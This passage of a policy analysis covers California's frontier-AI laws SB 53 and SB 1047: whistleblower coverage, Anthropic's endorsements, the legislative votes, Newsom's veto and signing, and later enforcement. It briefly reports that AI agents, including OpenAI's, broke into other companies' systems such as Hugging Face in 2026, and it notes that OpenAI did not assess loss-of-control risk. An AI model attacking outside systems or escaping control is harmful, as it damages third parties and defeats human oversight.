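The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a similarly wide group. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it defined an employee as anyone who performed services for an employer. It expressly included corporate officers, as well as contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. A separate clause barred developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess or manage that risk.

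On 5 September a much narrower term, "covered employee", replaced this definition. It means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Contractors, advisers and outside firms lost their protection. Employees in other jobs kept theirs only when reporting a violation of the law. The committee's September analysis noted that the bill no longer protected outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

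It is unclear how many employees remain covered. LawAI says a court could limit coverage to the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk, or extend it to anyone with some responsibility for information security. The wider reading has some support because SB 53 uses a separate definition of a critical safety incident for whistleblowers, which includes theft of model weights even if it causes only property damage. Someone who guards the weights is arguably responsible for that risk. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has settled the question.

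The September text extended the rules to more employers. The July text covered only developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, but the signed law forbids every frontier developer from retaliating.

### Does protection begin only after harm?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 in most cases protects employees only after harm has occurred. It said they may report just four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death or injury.

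SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm. Its list of incidents helps determine which employees are covered, not what they may report. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The employee may also report a violation of the law's rules on safety plans, incident reports and honest statements. A risk exists before anyone is hurt, and a company can ignore its safety plan without hurting anyone. When a newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who spoke up before harm occurred, he said he thought it applied "before or after".

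The newspaper's critics have a stronger case about how serious a danger has to be. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not a correct prediction. But the employee must still have reason to think that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the law lists. An employee with strong evidence that a model might kill 30 people would not qualify on this ground. LawAI notes that New York's law protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

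The September amendments also made it harder for employees to qualify for protection. Under the July text, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The signed law also requires reasonable cause to believe that they pose a specific and substantial danger to health or safety. An employee who reported a risk of $2 billion in property damage but no danger to people would have been protected under the July text, but might not be under the signed law.

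The definition of catastrophic risk now also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful activity can still be dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which damaged people's health. However, the whistleblower rules are wider than the rest of SB 53 in that they cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. A safety researcher could warn the state about a model that the company's safety plan doesn't have to cover because it is too small.

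### Broken promises

The right to report violations of SB 53 is important because it covers a large developer's departures from its own safety plan, which break state law. Any employee, including those outside the safety team, may report such a departure under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

This addresses a concern of the governor's working group. In a passage the Assembly committee quoted, the group observed that a company could create a clear risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet break no law. A large developer that did this would now be breaking the law.

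But if a company promises little, its employees will have few broken promises to report. They may also find it hard to expose a hidden incident early, because a developer must report most kinds of incident only after they have caused death or injury, and usually breaks no law by staying silent until then. The newspaper's complaint about timing is fair on this point.

### Three people notice the same danger

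Larch is an imaginary large frontier developer that is about to release a model. Three people notice that nobody has tested whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Larch's safety plan does not mention such a test. One of the three is an engineer who makes the model run faster, another is a contractor Larch hired to look for dangerous answers, and the third is a researcher on Larch's safety team. All three have good reason to think the model could contribute to hundreds of deaths, and each tells the Attorney General.

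| | General law alone | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety researcher | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The general law alone protects none of them, because no law requires the test. Under SB 53 as signed, Larch could lawfully end the contractor's contract over the report, even though the contractor may do much the same work as the researcher.

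Now suppose Larch had promised the test in its safety plan and released the model without it. The engineer could report this as a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would forbid Larch to retaliate. The contractor would still have no protection under either law, unless a court decided that the contractor was legally an employee. LawAI thinks a court might decide this for someone on a long-term, full-time contract with one company.

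Timing could still be a problem for the engineer. If Larch had promised in its plan to run the test before release, it might not break the law until it released the model without it. An engineer who spoke up a week earlier, when the warning would be most useful, would be reporting a violation that had not yet happened.

### How the protection works

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects incident reports. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told the office about a violation, but it might not protect one who reported a danger that broke no law.

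Large developers must also give covered employees an internal way to report dangers anonymously. The company has to update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but SB 53 bans retaliation only if the employee has reasonable cause for concern. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company discovered who they were and fired them.

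In a lawsuit, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the firing or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

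State fines add little pressure. According to LawAI, the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost more, but the amount is uncertain. LawAI expects successful whistleblowers to recover damages, but Luskin warns that SB 53 does not specify damages or back pay and will probably lead to further litigation over them. Luskin also notes that companies may still require employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

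SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a US Senate hearing that departing staff could lose their shares in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention such threats. A court might well decide that a company prevents a protected report if it threatens to take back an employee's shares for contacting the Attorney General. But that ruling would not help someone who wanted to criticise the company publicly, and it is unclear whether the law covers people who have already left.

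Even if the law protects an employee well, their report may not lead to any action. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Larch's safety researcher could keep their job, and the company could still release the untested model.

### Trade secrets and wider coverage

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. The sponsors wanted to protect the public, he said, but they also took the companies' concerns seriously.

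Protecting contractors too would add some risk of abuse, and a contractor may later work for a competitor. But the law's other limits on that risk would work just as well for contractors. It protects only reports made inside the company or to government, and it requires reasonable cause. Reports to the state are exempt from the public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing reports to other parts of government.

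In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to including contractors for a different reason, which was that calling them "employees" could later cause confusion about their legal status. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the groups suggested the term "covered person", which could include both employees and contractors. That would have met this objection without removing anyone's protection. They also complained that people "involved with" managing risk could be a large group, and the September text uses the narrower phrase "responsible for".

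By September, the groups opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law already protected reports of illegal conduct, which was a clear standard, whereas researchers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. This ambiguity is a drawback of protecting reports about lawful conduct. But if the law protects only reports of violations, employees cannot safely warn the state about dangers that legislators have not foreseen.

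The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, backed an early draft of SB 53. Margaux Ewen, who directs its whistleblower programme, called the narrower definition "concerning" and said the widest possible coverage best protects whistleblowers and the public. Rosenberg said Oakland Privacy had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The committee still listed both groups as supporters on 11 September, though they may not have had time to update their positions.

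According to the San Francisco Public Press, the working group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, for "stronger accountability benefits". It also suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risks even when no law had been broken. SB 53 partly adopted the second suggestion, protecting such reports only when they come from a small group of employees and concern very large risks.

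### Aviation and health care

The newspaper compared SB 53 with laws for other industries where mistakes can be fatal. It found that aviation employees and contractors may report safety hazards before anyone is hurt. California's health-care law protects staff, contractors and patients who report suspected unsafe care. Neither requires a report to involve a minimum number of likely deaths. A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025 would similarly protect AI employees, including contractors and former employees, who report security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith.

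California already protected health-care workers who reported safety practices that might be legal, although Wiener told the newspaper that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect such reports. Health-care workers arguably need this protection less than AI employees do, because hospitals have to follow detailed safety rules, and a nurse who sees a danger can often point to a rule the hospital has broken.

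## What Anthropic's endorsements did for the two bills

Anthropic gave each bill some support after Wiener had cut it back. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, and he vetoed it less than six weeks later. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed the bill three weeks later. Much else had changed between the two decisions, and judging by the public record, Anthropic's firmer endorsement of SB 53 contributed less to the signing than the timing suggests.

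### The offer of July 2024

Anthropic addressed its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied Wiener. They were the two people best placed to change the text of SB 1047, which needed the committee's approval to reach the Assembly floor.

Anthropic said it "may or may not support the bill" if it got only some of its amendments, which gave Wiener little idea of whether a partial deal would secure its support. Anthropic also predicted that its changes would win over other opponents, because it blamed much of the opposition on provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes.

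The table shows how closely each bill's final text matched Anthropic's requests. "Yes" includes near matches and cases where SB 53 never contained the provision Anthropic disliked.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on missing or unimplemented plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly | Yes |
| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the plan when judging the developer's care | Yes | No |
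| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | Yes |
| Let an existing agency raise the size thresholds, but not lower them | Partly | No |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Probably | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the plan | No | Partly |
| Drop whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly | Yes |
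| Expect less exact and repeatable testing | At most partly | Yes |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Probably | Yes |
| Remove perjury and other criminal terms | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the catch-all category of harm, and exempt authorised military and intelligence work | Catch-all kept | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted plan | Yes | Yes |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost | Partly | Yes, in effect |
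| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes |

SB 1047 met or probably met six of Anthropic's 16 requests and partly met up to six more. If each partial success counts as half, Anthropic got a little over half of what it asked for.

SB 53 matches 13 of Anthropic's 15 requests, including nearly all the limits on the state. One of the two it leaves out is liability after a catastrophe, which was the core of Anthropic's proposal. SB 1047 included that liability, along with more state enforcement than Anthropic wanted.

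Wiener started again in 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53, which never had rules on cloud customers or prices. Anthropic's bargaining therefore does not account for all of the concessions to developers.

### The verdict of August 2024

In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic called the amended SB 1047 "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign.

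Anthropic feared that the Government Operations Agency could use its power over auditors to restore the detailed state control that the amendments had removed, though Anthropic thought this unlikely. It also listed three requests that Wiener had not met, on cloud customers, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers. It expected the burdens to be manageable if state officials showed restraint.

The letter also contained useful arguments for signing. Anthropic said that companies like itself could probably comply, that its worries about innovation had greatly diminished, and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. A regulated company knows the costs of compliance and usually has a reason to exaggerate them, so Anthropic's claim that they were bearable was somewhat credible. Rivals could answer that Anthropic already had a safety plan and would benefit from a law that required them to write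 one too.

But the letter also gave Newsom reasons not to sign the bill. Amodei wrote that it had drawn so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the danger of burdensome or illogical rules until very late. A year later, he told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

### The opponents stayed opposed

Anthropic predicted that the changes to SB 1047 would broaden support, but they largely did not. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it. Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August, after the amendments, that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". In total, 165 companies and organisations registered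 opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Some of these opponents objected to any state law of this kind because they thought Congress should regulate AI, so no amendment would have satisfied them.

Wiener offered another explanation in October 2025 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that people had projected their hopes and fears onto SB 1047, and that opponents often described a far larger bill than the one he had written. Before introducing it, he had sent drafts to people in the industry, some of whom called the draft reasonable but later opposed the bill. He had also made large amendments for developers of open models well before August.

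Wiener has an obvious interest in blaming misunderstanding. But if he is even partly right, changes to the text could win over only some opponents, because many were not reacting to it.

### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. The bill also took no account of how people used a model, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions". He wanted a law that was based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep up with it.

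The August amendments did almost nothing about the first two objections. None of them extended the bill to smaller models or tied a developer's duties to how people used its model. The new $10 million floor for fine-tuning narrowed the bill slightly, and the one-way threshold Anthropic had requested would have narrowed it further. In the letter meant to inform Newsom's decision, Amodei had presented the focus on large developers as a strength because it would largely spare smaller companies. Newsom gave that focus as a reason for the veto.

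Wiener's amendments helped a little with the lack of evidence, because under the reasonable care standard courts could consider how little anyone yet knew about preventing catastrophes. The amendments were at best neutral for keeping up with the technology, because they removed a specialist office but left another agency able to change the compute threshold.

Newsom did not object to liability, audits or the size of the penalties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models without criticising it, and he wrote that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors". Read literally, his message suggests that Wiener's largest concessions addressed objections the governor did not share.

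That reading could be wrong for two reasons. Newsom was judging the amended bill, and he might have objected to the Frontier Model Division or the perjury clause if they had remained. He may also have had reasons he didn't state. He had spoken that month about protecting California's lead in AI, and the newsletter Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that he "buckled under industry pressure".

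Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later supports the second doubt. Like SB 1047, SB 53 relies on a compute threshold and ignores how people use a model, and it even adds a test of company size. He signed it even though the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups had repeated his old complaint in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted. The groups pointed out that small companies can build risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and that the governor's own working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

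Newsom may have worried less about SB 53 covering the wrong models because it required so little of their developers. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to pay for yearly audits and risk a lawsuit over its precautions. If so, the severity of SB 1047 mattered in 2024, even though the veto message focused on its scope.

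### Plenty of votes, one signature

A California bill of this kind needs a majority of all the members in each chamber, or 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Committees follow the same rule, and the Assembly committees in the table had 15 members each. The figures for SB 53 come from LegiScan, and the one for SB 1047 comes from California Compute, a website about the state's AI laws.

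| Vote | For and against | Votes needed | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | 21 | 11 |
| SB 53, Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37–0 | 21 | 16 |
| SB 53, Assembly privacy committee, 16 July 2025 | 10–0 | 8 | 2 |
| SB 53, Assembly Appropriations Committee, 29 August 2025 | 11–1 | 8 | 3 |
| SB 53, Assembly privacy committee, 11 September 2025 | 12–1 | 8 | 4 |
| SB 53, Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59–7 | 41 | 18 |
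| SB 53, Senate, 13 September 2025 | 29–8 | 21 | 8 |

The San Francisco Public Press reported the Assembly vote as 57–7. The counts differ, perhaps because members can add their votes after the roll call, but both show a wide margin.

Political scientists call a coalition "minimal winning" if it wins but would lose if any member left. Every concession in such a coalition secures support that the leader needs, while in a larger coalition some concessions may go to people whose support makes no difference.

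The coalition in the legislature was much larger than it had to be. SB 53 would still have passed if 18 of its supporters in the Assembly and eight in the Senate had stayed away. Nor is there much sign that the cuts produced these margins. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32–1 three months before the August 2024 concessions. In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee approved the most demanding version of SB 53, with outside audits and a $10 million maximum fine, without a single vote against. (The unanimous Senate vote in May 2025 shows less, because the bill did not yet contain any transparency rules.)

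The governor was different because no one else's support could replace his. In theory, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. That means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, the number the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists for other vetoed bills. SB 53 passed both chambers with more than two-thirds, as did SB 1047 in its first Senate vote. But California's legislators had not overridden any veto for more than 40 years, and they did not override the veto of SB 1047. Many members will vote for a bill but won't oppose a governor of their own party to enact it.

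The smallest coalition that could make either bill law was 41 Assembly members, 21 senators and Newsom. Anthropic had no vote, so its support could be worth a concession only if it influenced someone in that coalition. Newsom was the one person whose agreement was both necessary and in doubt.

This analysis leaves out Wicks's committee and Wiener's negotiations with industry opponents. The committee could have stopped SB 53 on the suspense file with little debate, whatever the rest of the Assembly thought. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported two days before the committee's decision that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while also trying to persuade Newsom. Some of the first round of cuts may have been needed to get the bill out of committee.

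The other is uncertainty, because a leader who cannot tell which supporters will stay may sensibly recruit more allies than the bill turns out to need. Wiener had lost a bill to a veto the year before, and he could not know which changes would prevent a second veto.

### Three weeks in September 2025

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on Monday, 8 September, three days after the final text went into print. The Assembly passed the bill on Friday, 12 September, and the Senate passed it the next day. It reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it on 29 September.

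Anthropic set no conditions this time. It wrote that the law would require what it and several rivals already did voluntarily, such as publishing safety frameworks and detailed reports on new models. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done its testing while growing fast and making a profit, so the other large companies could too. He also liked the exemption for smaller companies, because Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors or look as if it did.

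Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, since it expected to change few of its own practices and the law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Its support could still be sincere, but Wiener probably could have won it with few concessions, because a company that already publishes its safety plan has good reasons to back a law that requires one, whether or not the maximum fine is lowered.

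Anthropic also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. It still thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and precautions, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Wiener's amendments had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on the last two points.

### Who wanted the cuts

Nobody has taken responsibility for the individual changes. Wiener's staff have confirmed the talks with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause. Otherwise, they have named only broad groups of participants, such as the governor's office and technology companies.

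Reporters from the San Francisco Public Press tried for months to learn more. In an interview on 17 September, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. A spokesperson declined to say who had taken part in particular edits, and Wiener's chief of staff, legislative director and communications director then did not respond to further emails. The newspaper next requested the legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communication with Wiener or his staff under an exemption that permits withholding such records but does not require it.

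Other companies probably influenced the text. According to the newspaper, Politico reported in July that Wiener had written to several AI companies to ask for suggestions. KQED linked to a later Politico story on the September amendments whose web address includes the words "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Gizmodo, also citing Politico, said the technology industry was partly responsible for a change that let some developers disclose less detailed information.

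On the podcast, Wiener said that choosing an agency to run a law is one of the most annoying parts of legislating. He said companies and campaigners lobby for the agencies they like, and the agencies often refuse the work. Settling on the Office of Emergency Services had been "a process", he said. So at least one of the September changes, moving incident reports away from the Attorney General, may owe as much to officials as to developers.

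Public statements offer some further clues. The table sets the main cuts beside what companies and trade groups are known to have wanted.

| Change to SB 53 | Known positions |
|---|---|
| No outside audits | No known request. Anthropic had doubts about SB 1047's audits in 2024 |
| Revenue test raised from $100 million to $500 million | Anthropic had proposed $100 million. The trade groups objected to judging developers by size |
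| Less detail in safety plans | The trade groups welcomed this. Anthropic wanted more detail about tests |
| Attorney General can no longer change the law's scope | No known request. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Anthropic asked for this in SB 1047. The trade groups objected to the July 2025 wording |
| Exemption for lawful federal activity | Anthropic asked for a similar one in SB 1047 |
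| Maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | No known request. The trade groups still called $1 million excessive |

Two of the seven changes resemble requests Anthropic made in 2024, and two go against what it said it wanted in 2025. The higher revenue test also went well beyond Anthropic's own proposal. Public statements are weak evidence, because a company can call for stricter rules in future while privately accepting looser ones now. Still, the record does not support the idea that Anthropic dictated the September text.

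The trade groups did not get any of the changes they asked for either: at least 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and an end to the special whistleblower rules. The July text had allowed 30 days to correct the least serious violations, but that provision was gone by September.

Transformer reported that the amendments of 29 August removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Anthropic did not announce its support until ten days later. Wiener could still have made the changes with an endorsement in mind, if he had been discussing one in August, but nothing published shows that he had.

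### Why Newsom signed

Newsom (2025) did not mention Anthropic or any other company in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, the one-page message explaining his decision. He wrote that his working group's report had given the state "a roadmap" and that SB 53 built on it. Two of the message's six paragraphs concern the federal government. He encouraged the Legislature to align the law with any national standards the federal government adopted, while keeping SB 53's protections as strong as they were. He also pointed to the clause that lets companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones.

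The announcement by the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), also credits the report and criticizes federal inaction. The working group's three leaders say in it that the law moves California towards the principles they outlined. Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation".

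Everyone involved in the decision mentions the working group's report. Wiener said on the podcast that two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for opponents to dismiss their recommendations as the work of SB 1047's supporters. The report also gave Newsom a way to sign an AI safety law without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

The report explains less about what SB 53 contains. It favoured outside assessment and protection for contractors, both of which SB 53 lacks, and it warned against company-size tests like the one SB 53 uses. Transformer observed that the report's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they included almost no legal liability. The report therefore helps explain why he was willing to sign a bill and why that bill created no new liability, but it does not explain the September cuts.

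Wiener said SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a law about transparency. The governor's administration helped refine SB 53, so it had probably already found the final version acceptable.

This is probably the most direct explanation for the signature, but it best explains the removal of liability, which happened before anyone drafted SB 53. It explains the later cuts much less well. Nobody has published a statement from Newsom or his staff that he would have vetoed the July text, or that he insisted on removing the audits.

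The largest developers fought SB 53 less openly than SB 1047. Google took no public position. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law includes a much narrower version, limited to federal rules at least as strict. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

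Companies still opposed SB 53, though more quietly. Transformer was told that they were complaining mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with ties to the Democratic Party. According to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of the industry's largest companies spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against the bill. The opposition was weaker partly because the bill's text was narrower, so the two explanations overlap.

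In 2025 Newsom stressed that Congress had not acted on frontier AI, but it had not passed a law in 2024 either. His veto message that year had even said that California might be justified in acting alone. The politics had changed by 2025. Wiener pointed out on the podcast that Republicans in Congress had tried to ban state AI laws without replacing them, and that the Senate had rejected the attempt 99 to 1. The failed ban left states free to legislate and gave a Democratic governor a popular cause, but it would have helped a stronger bill in the same way.

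KQED called Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a big win for Wiener and said it might help convince Newsom. Wiener said at the time that he was grateful and called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of responsible innovation. But he did not mention the endorsement when he explained on the podcast how he got from the veto to the signature. The sponsors' statements at the signing also focused on other people's work. Sneha Revanur of Encode spoke of working with Wiener and Newsom, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a several-year campaign by Wiener and the sponsors.

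Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". The trade groups that joined the negotiations still opposed SB 53 when Newsom signed it.

A forecast by Dean Ball gives a rough idea of how much the endorsement could have added to SB 53's chances. In the first days of September, before Anthropic announced its position, Ball told Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. He had just left a job advising the White House on AI and had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the bill's chances. If he was right, the endorsement, the second round of cuts and everything else that followed could together have raised the probability by at most 25 percentage points. One person's guess is weak evidence, and Ball may already have expected Anthropic's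 support. But if he was even roughly right, SB 53 was already likely to become law while it still let the Attorney General change its scope and required every theft of model weights to be reported. Wiener did not remove those provisions until 5 September.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably helped most with the worry about competitiveness. If Governor Newsom feared that the law would drive AI companies away, he could point to a fast-growing San Francisco company that wanted it. He could have made much the same argument in 2024, when Anthropic told him it could live with SB 1047, but he vetoed that bill.

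## How SB 53 has worked and where it has been copied

In SB 53's first year, developers published new safety documents, a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety document, and no fine became public. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, Newsom, OpenAI and Anthropic all called for stricter rules, including some that supporters of the California bills had failed to get in 2024 and 2025.

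### What companies have published

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies also kept their earlier voluntary safety policies. OpenAI told Fortune that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

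A company can reduce its legal risk by having two plans. It can put its more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and limit its SB 53 plan to what it is sure to do. The state can fine it for departing from the SB 53 plan, but not simply for falling short of the voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

OpenAI has also continued to publish system cards with its new models, as the law allows. The information available to the public has therefore changed less than the legal force of some of the promises, much as Anthropic predicted when it endorsed the bill.

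### The accusations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's May framework says the company will assess every new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI is to place the model in one of three risk tiers, which determine the precautions the company must take.

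OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework does not cover loss of control. The missing assessment therefore concerns the danger that OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

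OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. That might answer the charge that it broke its own plan. It would not fully answer a charge that it failed to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 requires large developers to do with each new frontier model. If a court found three violations, the fines could reach $3 million.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

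Before SB 53, a watchdog that caught a developer skipping a promised assessment could do little more than publicise the lapse. Now it can also point to a possible breach of state law. But outsiders can check only the promises that leave some evidence in public documents.

### What the state knows

At the legislature's hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan said "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. She did not accuse any particular company. Her committee had added audits to the bill in July 2025, but the final law does not include them, so the state has no routine way to check compliance. SB 1047 would have required both a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General and a yearly audit.

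The California Attorney General said in a statement about the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that his office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November relies on older statutes.

Official reports will not show how SB 53 has worked until 2027, when the first summary of incidents and the first advice on the law's scope are due. The plan for CalCompute is due on 1 January 2027, and the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no report as filed.

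In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of the law. It argues that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence. The paper calls the law "a critical first step" but says California should strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the state hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

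So far the law has supplied little of that evidence. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins came from voluntary disclosures. The study also leaves California to settle several basic matters, including how much detail a safety framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have ties to the law they assess. Singer and co-author Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group, which first proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Because of these ties, their criticisms of the law carry more weight than their praise.

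### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it when Newsom signed the California bill. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published in the San Francisco Public Press, that California had enacted its law first but traded away provisions on safety and liability.

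Hochul then proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with language close to SB 53's. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did early in 2026. The table compares the two versions with California's law.

| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
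| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Specialist state office | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services | No |

New York kept its short 72-hour deadline, although it begins only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The state also gained an office to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports, much like SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the office will work better than California's arrangement.

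Illinois had enacted its own law, S.B. 315, by July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its client alert "Illinois raises the bar on frontier AI", which suggests Illinois went further than its predecessors in at least some respects.

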